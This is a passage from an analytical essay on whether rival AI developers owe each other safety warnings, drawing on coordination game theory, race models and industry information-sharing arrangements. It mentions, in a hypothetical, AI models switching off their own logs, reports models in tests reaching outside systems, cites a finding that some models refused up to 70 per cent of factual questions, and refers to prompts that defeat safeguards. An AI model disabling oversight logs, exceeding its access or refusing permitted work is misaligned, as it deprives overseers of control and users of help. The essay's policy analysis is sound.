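We-reasoning cannot give A the missing information either. The repair depends on a fact that only B has, and A cannot work out what happened to B's logs by reasoning about what the two of them ought to do. We-reasoning might still lead two companies that are out of contact to both choose the best-known mailbox, or to both train more cautiously.

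A still has duties that don't depend on a reply. It can stop training on tasks beyond the length at which its scores fail, or postpone its larger model until it understands the fault better. It should also keep a clear written record of what it found, to send as soon as a route opens. If B works behind state secrecy, A might be able to ask its own government to pass on a warning, since governments sometimes have contacts that companies lack. If such a route exists, though, a message can reach B after all, and A may have a duty to try it.

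The companies may also be out of contact because they failed to exchange telephone numbers last year. If they could easily have done so, and knew that faults of this kind turn up from time to time, each may be to blame. They would then have to answer for that failure if there were an accident, though this doesn't mean they have a duty to share in April. For the same reason, a company that can't be reached today can have a duty to be reachable by next year.

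### How much each must know about what the other knows

A may also be able to send a message but not know whether it arrived. B could confirm that it had, but might then not know whether the confirmation arrived. This can go on without end, and common knowledge would require every confirmation.

Game theorists call a version of this puzzle the coordinated attack problem. Two generals can win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) turned a closely related problem into a game in which two players face one of two situations and only one player learns which.

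In a version for A and B, the companies may or may not face a common danger. If they do not, sharing information only leaves them worse off. If they do, they are in the common-danger game, where each gains 6 if both share and a company that shares alone gains nothing. Only A learns whether there is a common danger. If there is, A's computer sends B a message reporting it without details. B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each company sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then has one chance to share, without knowing what the other is doing.

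Suppose that one message in ten goes missing, and that sharing costs 4. A company then does better to share only if it gives the other more than a 2/3 chance of sharing too. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If B has received nothing, there is probably no danger. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through, the situation in which no message goes out has a probability of 0.51 and the other has a probability of 0.49. The chance that a danger exists and the message went missing is 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049. Given B's silence from A, the probability of a danger is therefore 0.049/(0.51 + 0.049), or about 0.09. B withholds.
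2. If A has sent a message and received no confirmation, either its message went missing, which had a probability of 0.1, or B's confirmation did, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that A's message arrived is therefore 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. If it didn't arrive, B will withhold, so A can give B at most a 0.47 chance of sharing. That is below 2/3, so A withholds.
3. If B has received A's message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing since, it is in the same position as A was. It gives its confirmation a 0.47 chance of having arrived, and knows that A withholds if it didn't. B withholds too.

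The same argument applies to every later message. A could receive a hundred confirmations and still withhold, because it would be unsure whether its own last message had arrived. Each company would know of the danger, know that the other knew, and so on through many levels, yet neither would share. Rubinstein emphasises that even a very large number of these levels can leave the players in a very different position from common knowledge.

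A more reliable network would not help. If a fraction *e* of messages go missing, a sender who has received no confirmation puts the chance that its message arrived at (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*). This is always less than 1/2. Even if only one message in a million goes missing, an unconfirmed message is still slightly more likely to have been lost than its confirmation.

The result changes if the cost of sharing is low. At a cost of 1, a company needs to give the other only a 1/6 chance of sharing, and 0.47 is well above that. A can then share whenever it learns of a danger, and B whenever it receives a message. Neither has a reason to depart from this rule, even without any confirmation. If one message in ten goes missing, the rule works up to a cost of about 2.8. Both companies could still withhold because each expects the other to, and that outcome is also stable, but uncertainty about messages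 no longer rules out sharing.

Even at a cost of 4, the problem comes partly from the confirmations. If A sent one message and neither company expected a confirmation, A would give the message a 0.9 chance of having arrived. That is above 2/3, so A could share after sending and B could share after receiving. But if A expects a confirmation and doesn't get one, its confidence that the message arrived drops from 0.9 to 0.47. The companies could also agree to send only one confirmation. A would then share if it received the confirmation, and B would share after sending it, because B would give it a 0.9 chance of arriving.

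Another solution is to use a neutral body. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a mediator who informs both players about the situation, so that neither has to wait for word from the other. The players can then coordinate if messages go missing rarely enough, even if neither is sure that the other has been informed. Suppose an institute sent A and B a notice each, and one notice in ten went missing. A company that received its notice would put the chance that the other had received one at 0.9, and both could share even if sharing alone meant a loss of 4. This favours a deposit with a third party, at least when a company would lose a lot by sharing alone.

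*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result extends beyond automatic email. The result survives a more realistic timing of messages, and it also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once, which plausibly describes developers whose safety staff see some of their rivals at one meeting and others at the next. It may hold even if the players can choose whether to communicate. A meeting that everyone attends, or a call between two companies, creates something much closer to common knowledge, because everyone can hear that everyone else has heard.

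Real companies may also not behave as the argument predicts, because it assumes that each company is certain that the other reasons in this way, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If A thought there was more than a 2/3 chance that B's managers would share once they had received a message or two, A would do better to share after a few confirmations.

More importantly, the game makes both companies act at once, whereas real companies can take turns. Suppose A gives up 4 to send its page first. If B receives it and understands that they share a danger, B gets 0 by staying silent, but it can give up 4 to reply and have a 0.9 chance of gaining 6, for an average net gain of 1.4. B therefore replies out of self-interest. The probability that both A's page and B's reply arrive is 0.81, so A can expect 0.81 × 6 − 4, or 0.86, from going first. If A only has to make an enquiry first,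 it risks even less.

A and B need something close to common knowledge only when sharing alone would seriously disadvantage the one who shares, they have to act at the same moment, and they cannot end the chain of confirmations. They can open a channel without it. Many theories of joint action do require common knowledge, so A and B may not be able to act jointly in the strict sense until they have spoken. But that is a reason for A to contact B, which A can do without knowing that B will answer.

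### Who should move first

A should move first, mainly because it knows there may be something to share and B does not. Schmid says that if you see somebody needs help and think I haven't noticed, you are responsible for getting us both to attend to the problem and be ready to act.

B's silence is no reason for A to wait. Petersson cites the philosopher Donald Regan's principle that the right thing to do is to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best possible result. Petersson takes the point of the principle to be that people must not treat one another's behaviour as fixed. B's behaviour is especially open to change because it rests on a mistake that A may be able to correct.

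If B ruled out a software fault before A had noticed anything wrong with its scores, B would be the one to move first. If both companies suspect a shared problem, neither should hold back out of politeness or in the hope that the other will reveal more. It does no harm if their messages cross, so each company can follow the rule of writing as soon as it has good reason to think that another may be affected.

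One unanswered email would not be enough. If one message in ten goes missing, the chance of losing both that email and a second message sent by an independent route is one in a hundred. B may also have received the first message but not seen how it related to missing logs. In that case, A should describe the problem differently or ask an institute to raise the question. If A has tried several routes and heard nothing, it is in much the same position as Schmid's passenger, who asked the whole carriage for help and got no answer.

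## What a developer owes when rivals may not share back

Suppose B answers A's enquiry but won't say whether it would share anything in return. A has to decide whether it still owes its part. On Aas's account, a member of a group is excused from doing its part only if it reasonably doubts that enough others will do theirs and is also ready to act if they do. Rivals that distrust one another but aren't ready to act are therefore not excused.

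### What it takes to be ready

The condition is Aas's answer to the problem of mutual refusal, a problem he takes from the philosopher Robert Goodin. Aas imagines a tow-truck company where nobody cares about the job, and each employee can truthfully say that the others wouldn't have helped. He thinks it would be ridiculous to conclude that none of them ought to do anything.

Lawford-Smith proposed that members must do their part unless they reasonably believe that the others won't. Aas tests this on the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards. Only the guards can kill him, it takes more than one, and surveillance stops them from conspiring. A guard who strikes alone faces horrible consequences, and no guard can be confident either that the others would join in or that they wouldn't. Aas thinks no guard has to strike first, so reasonable uncertainty can be enough to excuse not acting.

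In a second version, some guards seem decent but would falter if an attempt began. All the guards are equally unsure of one another, but only those who would have joined the attempt are blameless.

How sure a member must be that others will follow depends partly on what happens if they don't. Developer A risks far less by sending one page than a guard does by striking alone, so it can't demand the same assurance.

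A person can be ready to help just by having the right intention, but a company's head of safety may be entirely willing to send a page that nobody has cleared for release. Applied to A, Aas's condition therefore seems to require at least a finished page that the lawyers and security staff have approved, and someone with the authority to send it. A should also decide in advance what B would have to do to make sharing reasonable, such as promising in writing to send its logs. Otherwise A can always ask for a little more assurance. If B's logs arrived, A should send its page within a day or two.

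Aas allows for bad luck. A soldier whose gun jams still counts as prepared to fire if he would have fired had he been able to. A can't use its approval process as the same kind of excuse, because A designed the process and can change it. Aas makes a similar point about German officers whose code of honour ruled out the lies they needed to evade the secret police. If they could have given up the code, and this wasn't too much to ask, then being ready to overthrow Hitler included being ready to give it up. The same reasoning applies to A's approval rules, which are easier to change than a code of honour.

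Competition could still remove a developer's duty even to be ready to share. Aas thinks members must be ready only if they have sufficient reason to be, given their other reasons and obligations. If A had good enough reason to keep its finding from B whatever B did, A would not have to be ready to share it.

### Five things that make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines when competition leads AI companies to neglect safety. It mostly assumes that companies care only about profit, which it describes as unrealistic but useful as a worst case. The paper is about investment in responsible development, so applying it to information sharing is an inference.

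Let *a* be a company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff if only the other cooperates, and *d* its payoff if neither does. If *p* is the chance that the other cooperates, cooperating is rational when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five factors concerns one of these letters. In the common-danger game, where each company needs both halves, *a* is 5, *b* is −1, and *c* and *d* are 0, so A shares if *p* is above 1/6. The last column shows how that threshold changes when one payoff changes.

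| Factor | What it means for sharing | Chance of B sharing that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| High trust (*p*) | A expects B to share back | Still 1/6, but A is more likely to think B meets it |
| Shared upside (*a*) | Both gain a lot from the combined findings | 1/9 if *a* rises from 5 to 8 |
| Low exposure (*b*) | A loses little if B stays silent | 1/11 if *b* rises from −1 to −0.5 |
| Low advantage (*c*) | A gains little by taking B's findings and keeping its own | 1/3 if *c* rises from 0 to 3 |
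| Shared downside (*d*) | Both suffer if both stay silent | 1/11 if *d* falls from 0 to −0.5 |

The advantage from not reciprocating, *c*, needs the most attention. If *c* reaches 5, A can't do better by sharing, however much it trusts B. This could happen if B's logs would help A build a more saleable product. The shared benefit is easier to secure because, as Felstead notes, sharing incidents prevents repeated mistakes and sharing safety research avoids duplicated work.

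A more serious danger usually changes several payoffs. If averting the accident were worth 12 to each company instead of 6, the threshold would fall to 1/12. But a company's payoffs include only its own losses, so they leave out most of what matters morally. Harm to other people counts towards A's duty whether or not they can sue.

Askell and colleagues observe that when one company shows more trust in another, the second has reason to return it, and that distrust spreads in the same way. Some forgiveness therefore helps, since otherwise a misunderstanding could end cooperation for good. Repeated dealings also help, because a company can reward rivals that share and punish those that don't. However, if AI develops very fast, companies may have few chances to do either. Close competitors have the most to gain from not reciprocating, so the two leading developers may find it hardest to exchange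 findings, even if each has what the other needs.

Sharing safety information is easier in one respect than slowing down, which is the kind of restraint people usually have in mind when they discuss AI races. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that pauses alone may lose ground while its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize, where an accident at any one would destroy what all three have at stake. In the model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way.

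A warning needs no such response, because B can use it even if B sends nothing back. If an accident at B would ruin A too, as in Gan's model, A also benefits when B repairs its AI models. Gan does not model developers sharing safety findings, but the comparison suggests that competition is a much better excuse for refusing to pause alone than for refusing to warn alone.

### A contract that rivals might want to sign

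The forum post *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that developers could each benefit from a contract to share all safety-relevant information. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means the highly capable system they are racing to build. The argument adapts a model by the philosopher Michael Strevens, who asked why scientists competing for credit would agree to share their results.

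In Strevens's model, each research programme has some probability of making a discovery given enough time. If two programmes would both make it, each has some probability of making it first. Strevens shows that certain kinds of information exchange make both programmes more likely to succeed without changing who would win a race between them. For instance, an exchange might move both forward by the same amount.

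Suppose programme F has a 50 per cent chance of ever succeeding and programme G a 40 per cent chance, independently of each other. If both would succeed, F has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding first. F then has a 42 per cent chance of making the discovery and G a 28 per cent chance. If sharing raises their chances of ever succeeding to 75 and 60 per cent, their chances of making the discovery rise to 57 and 33 per cent. Both programmes gain because the chance that nobody makes the discovery falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

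Strevens does not show that sharing everything is the best arrangement. A contract might instead require stronger programmes to share more, or all programmes to share equal amounts. But either way somebody would have to measure the information, and he thinks simpler contracts are more likely to work in practice.

According to the post, AI developers probably wouldn't sign a contract to share everything. One might gain more than another, and leaders of successful groups tend to think their chances are better than average. Sharing everything could also speed up capabilities more than safety. A contract to share only safety-relevant information looks more promising, because a developer has a reason to sign if it cares at least a little about safety and doesn't expect the exchange to change its chances of winning.

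The post also explains why developers may need a contract. In an alternative model by the philosopher Remco Heesen, scientists voluntarily share intermediate results because each result earns them credit. This works if later stages don't earn more credit relative to their difficulty than earlier ones. According to the post, AI development will probably break this condition, since most of the reward may go to whoever completes the last step.

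The assumption about the chances of winning is the weakest part of the argument, because safety findings often have commercial uses. A commenter on the 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that research on scalable oversight makes up much of the labs' safety work and is also quite useful for capabilities. Scalable oversight means supervising models on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check directly. The repair that A and B need is similar, because a company that can score long tasks properly will probably train safer and more useful models.

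Even so, the exchange might not help either company overtake the other, since both would get the same repair and it might move them forward equally. The assumption fails more clearly when only one side can use what it learns.

Sharing safety information can benefit a developer even if it slightly lowers the developer's chance of winning. Suppose A cares only about winning safely, has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and sees a 20 per cent chance of an accident that would wipe out the prize. A's chance of winning safely is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. If sharing halves the chance of an accident, A benefits as long as its chance of winning stays above about 53 per cent, because 0.53 × 0.9 is also about 0.48.

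A developer with good reason to sign a sharing contract may still have reason to break it, since it might do best by reading its rival's findings and hiding its own. The post acknowledges that a developer may want to renege when a finding would also make a rival's models more capable. It suggests that companies could commit themselves through public statements, but these are hard to enforce if nobody outside a company knows what it has found. Askell and colleagues compare the scheme run by American nuclear operators with the chemical industry's. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

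The argument affects what A owes even before A and B have a contract. If A would gain from a contract under which both companies share, it can hardly cite competition as a sufficient reason for being unwilling to share if B does. A can also tell B now that it would sign such a contract.

### When it helps to know how strong a rival is

A safety warning may reveal how capable its sender's models are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a formal model to show that revealing capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. The players in their model are states developing a military technology. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes them simply as actors, but applying the results to companies is still an inference.

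In the model, two players each start with some research capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. The player with the higher performance is more likely to win and use the technology. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each player gets 1 for its own safe victory, 1 − *η* for its rival's, and 0 for a disaster, where *η* measures enmity.

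A race is decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because developers gain more by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose the better performer always wins the race and each player knows the other's capability. The leader then chooses the highest safety level at which its rival would not gain by cutting corners to overtake it. That level is the leader's lead in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If *η* is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. One that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Learning that its rival is close therefore leads the leader to take more risk than learning that it is far behind.

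When players know only their own capability, much of the danger comes from weak players who can't tell how far behind they are. They cut corners in a race they might have given up if they had known. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American missile programme in the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

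In one set of simulations, with *η* at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, in which case it is more dangerous. A race is always at least as safe when players don't know even their own capability as when they know only their own.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that players who expect rapid progress probably think small leads matter a lot, and many AI companies do expect it. Enmity may also be high, at least between countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on China: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." In the model, a player who took that literally would have an *η* of 1 and see a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. These are poor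 conditions for two evenly matched developers to announce how capable they are.

Rivals may not announce that they have a model capable of AI research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release.

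Gan reaches a more favourable conclusion about a different kind of openness. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. In his illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, but with immediate publication it would take 69 months. This is compatible with Emery-Xu and colleagues' result, because their players learn how strong their rival is but keep any lead they had, whereas Gan's labs lose theirs. Real companies would fall between the two cases because, as Gan notes, they publish late and keep some research private. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

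Neither model covers the kind of information that A and B hold. A repair to a training method doesn't have to reveal how strong either company is, but it may reduce the performance a developer gives up for each unit of safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this amount fixed, but it is easy to change in the extreme case above. If both players receive a fix that halves it, the leader's safety level doubles. A leader that is 0.45 ahead can then be completely safe instead of half safe.

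The model also suggests that developers shouldn't ignore companies that are behind. The race becomes more dangerous the more a disaster depends on the eventual loser's safety as well as the winner's. Companies run risky AI models whether or not they are winning, so a trailing company's failures matter to everyone.

A should therefore describe the fault on its page but leave out how well its models perform and when the next one is due. This is harder when the capability is itself the danger, as with hacking. In that case, A could tell its rivals what to test for without sharing its own results, or give the results only to a neutral body.

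### Reasons to withhold

Companies keep some safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, says that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and that he has felt no pressure not to publish. Steven Adler, another former employee, says that he did meet resistance. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind. Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish, though they weighed the benefits against the effort.

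These accounts concern publication, and a company that doesn't publish a finding might still tell its rivals privately. The post's author is confident that companies withhold some safety research but much less sure why, and thinks most of the withholding is probably due to lack of time and to many results being only modestly interesting. Companies also have other reasons for withholding research, and some of them are good.

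Some findings, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, would help attackers. According to the post, companies should still withhold details like these. This justifies choosing the audience carefully, but it doesn't justify telling B nothing. A can send the prompt to the people at B who would repair the safeguard, or describe the weakness in enough detail for them to find it themselves. The risk of a leak grows with each recipient, so A may reasonably refuse to give these details to a company with poor security until that security improves, but it could still tell the company that the safeguard is unreliable.

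The post gives two more reasons of this kind. A preliminary finding might cause a false alarm, and future models trained on public reports of misbehaviour might learn to misbehave. Both are stronger reasons against publishing a finding than against sharing it in a private note that makes clear how uncertain it is.

A company may also fear that a finding will help a reckless rival go faster. That risk depends on whether A is sending a warning or a fix. A warning that the scores fail on long tasks gives B a reason to slow down, and if B ignores it, B is no more dangerous than before. If B would train its larger model anyway, a fix makes that model safer. But if B has stopped because of the fault, a fix could remove the only thing holding it back, so A might first ask for some assurance about B's other safeguards.

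The race model gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If only the trailing player gets the fix that halves the cost of safety, it can overtake while giving up less safety, so overtaking becomes more attractive. A leader that is 0.45 ahead then lowers its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.47. This reduction is real but small, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of making the trailing player's own models safer.

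Sharing findings that improve capabilities, however, could cause the harm that A wants to prevent, because it could help a rival catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, finds that a trailing player that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between bitter enemies, though, a larger gap makes the race riskier, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of related work. A would have to know its rival fairly well to rely on either result.

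If A went further and let careless companies fail, it couldn't control how much harm B's failure did, and the people hurt wouldn't have agreed to serve as a lesson. Letting them fail has two possible benefits, according to the forum post. An embarrassing but limited failure can build support for regulation, and companies that can't borrow safety research have to pay for their own, which leaves them less to spend on capabilities. But the post also includes a warning that withholding could leave the most powerful systems with a company that has lower safety standards.

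Sharing would still burden A, since it takes staff time and may be embarrassing. A has found a problem but no solution, and a former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that such findings were much harder to publish. A company can also lose a competitive advantage by sharing, because safety may attract corporate customers and a company that is ahead on safety would benefit from stricter laws. The post describes a 2025 study of self-driving car companies in which Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry treated safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share crash data.

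These drawbacks of sharing don't all count equally. Staff time and embarrassment are weak reasons for leaving people in danger. Keeping the advantage of being the only safe company is also a weak reason, because that advantage depends on the other companies staying unsafe. A may profit from having been more careful than B, but profiting from a danger that A could remove by sharing one page is much harder to justify.

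Sharing the page would harm A more if it revealed a training method that took years to develop. A may then owe B less than the full page, but it can usually still share part of it. A could tell B that the scores become unreliable above a certain length, which would be enough to make B check its models, and keep back the method until the two companies agree on terms. If even that warning would lose A its lead, A could ask a neutral body to pass it on without naming the source. A company that hasn't considered any of these options can't yet say that sharing would do it too much harm.

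## What developers have shared so far

Unlike A and B, the largest real developers have been in touch with each other. Six of them agreed in March 2025 to share some safety-relevant information, and three of the six have been meeting since July 2026 to plan a common standards body. Some of the industry has therefore begun to coordinate, but companies outside these arrangements still have not agreed to coordinate with each other or with the companies inside them.

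### The agreement of March 2025

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement, and in May 2026 they were still the only companies sharing under it. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) lists the three categories of information it covers: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include poisoned training data, and capabilities of concern include model autonomy, roughly a model's capacity to act without human direction.

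The agreement is voluntary. It gives members a protected way to share, but the Forum's descriptions of it include no requirement to share any finding. A member that withholds a finding therefore probably breaks no promise. If withholding it is wrong, it is wrong for the same reasons as in A's case, but the member can't claim that it had no channel for sharing.

The Forum received its mandate to set up information sharing in July 2023, and its member companies reached an agreement 20 months later. It spent the last year of that period working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several ways of getting past safeguards and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers in similar jobs at the other companies.

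That was a modest preliminary step that needed no agreement. The findings were already public, so notifying rivals revealed nothing more, and it made the right engineers more likely to see them. A could do the same by publishing its page and asking a neutral body to point it out to B's engineers.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts about biology or hacking that could serve a harmless or dangerous purpose. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

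This is the Forum's account of its own work, and it contains no figures. The six companies may have exchanged hundreds of warnings or a dozen, and one company may have supplied most of them. It makes sense to keep the contents secret, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. But a yearly total for each category would help them little and would make the claim much easier to assess. For now, the Forum's reports are decent evidence that its members can exchange warnings, but not of how often they do so when they should.

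### Two other sources of evidence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Four of the questions were about information sharing.

| Question | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does the company share information with other companies? | 9 |
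| Does it share non-public information with governments? | 2 |
| Has it joined a forum or mechanism for sharing? | 16 |
| Does that forum share information on risks? | 7 |

Joining a forum appears to be a poor guide to whether a company shares information about risks with its rivals. All 16 companies got credit for joining one because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers could not establish that any company shared such information there, so only seven got credit for sharing it, mostly because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

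The scores are also a poor guide to private sharing. The companies had promised to share information, but not to publish proof of it, so a company that telephoned its rivals with warnings every week would score zero if it never mentioned this in public. The two initial scorers agreed on about three-quarters of all the scores before the team discussed the rest. Forum members averaged 74 per cent across all the commitments and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent, but this may be partly because members write more about what they do.

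In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models that the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of its own safeguards so that the tests could run properly. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

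Two close competitors were therefore able to let each other look for faults and publish what they found. This was still easier than what A and B need to do, because neither company had to explain how it trained its models. But a similar exercise might help B, because testers from another company would not start by suspecting B's software and might notice sooner that the models were switching off the logs.

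### The talks of 2026

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the same day that the companies had been in contact about safety for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). He thought they needed no antitrust waiver for this.

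Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a safety standards body before the public debate about it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, but The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that discussions had already begun. etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) dates the first working-group meetings to July. In August, an outsider relying only on public statements would have thought the three companies had no plans to organise themselves beyond the Forum.

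Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have given their planned body the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. The comparison is imperfect because FINRA answers to a government agency.

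*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, by the journalist 李, describes the plan in more detail. The body would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

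Rules for reporting incidents might not help a company in B's position. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes reporting, which usually goes one way from a company to an authority, from sharing, which goes in several directions. If A reported its bad scores to the new body, this would not help B unless the body also questioned other developers.

A person who had worked with the Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution. The criticism has some force here, since all three organisers already belong to the Forum and don't need a new body just to warn one another. They might need one for audits and tests that a company can't quietly decline. In Collins's terms, the three are now at most a coalition, but the new body could be a group agent, which could then have duties of its own, such as passing on a warning.

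The companies have since acted together in public at least once. On 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which urges organisations to adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The Standard's *'Do not ignore this'* reports that the US National Security Agency had announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to existing systems. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received a briefing but couldn't yet give all the details.

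It isn't clear who briefed whom, and government officials may have done most of the organising. It is also unclear how serious the danger is, because another government statement said that recent advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. But the companies told the public what to do without explaining what anyone had discovered, and a partial warning from A to B would work in the same way.

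### Who is still outside

No single arrangement includes every important developer. The table lists the Forum's sharing members as of May 2026, the Alliance's as of October, and the companies that attended a White House meeting of the accord's signatories in December.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it is for | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Confidential sharing in three categories | SpaceX, Nvidia, Mistral and all Chinese developers, among others |
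| Planned standards authority | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Common rules for tests, audits and incident reports | Meta and many developers of open models, from the first round of assessments |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 100 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face | Developing and sharing tools for AI safety and cyber defence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI |
| White House accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Controls and audits inside each company | Amazon, Microsoft and all Chinese developers, among others |

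SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is the clearest American example of a company that can talk to its rivals but has no sharing agreement with them. It met the other signatories of the accord and government officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to introduce controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Each company does these things by itself, and none of the milestones CNA reported involves telling the other companies what the auditors find.

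Nvidia created the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026. In Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, responds to the suggestion that members won't share with rivals. He concedes that someone will always ask whether sharing is best for their own company, but points to the number of companies taking part. That number is weak evidence that they will share, for the same reason that membership of the government consortium was. Microsoft belongs to both the Alliance and the Forum, so it could pass general warnings between them, though presumably not what it learns in confidence.

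A newcomer has to wait for an invitation or approval. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. The Linux Foundation is vetting hundreds of applicants who are waiting to join the Alliance. Vetting makes sense when the information could help an attacker. But a new company may train several models while it waits, and it is likely to have fewer safety staff than existing members.

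Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not belong to the Forum and have not joined the three-company talks or signed the accord. They appear in American proposals mainly as a danger. One bill before Congress would make it easier for AI companies to tell one another about Chinese attempts to take their data. Such warnings are legitimate, but a Chinese laboratory can also have an accident, which could hurt people in any country. American and Chinese developers have still largely not agreed to coordinate, and publishing findings is the most dependable way for them to share safety information.

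### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models in tests or training had reached other people's real computer systems. These events raise the question of whether an earlier warning between rivals would have helped.

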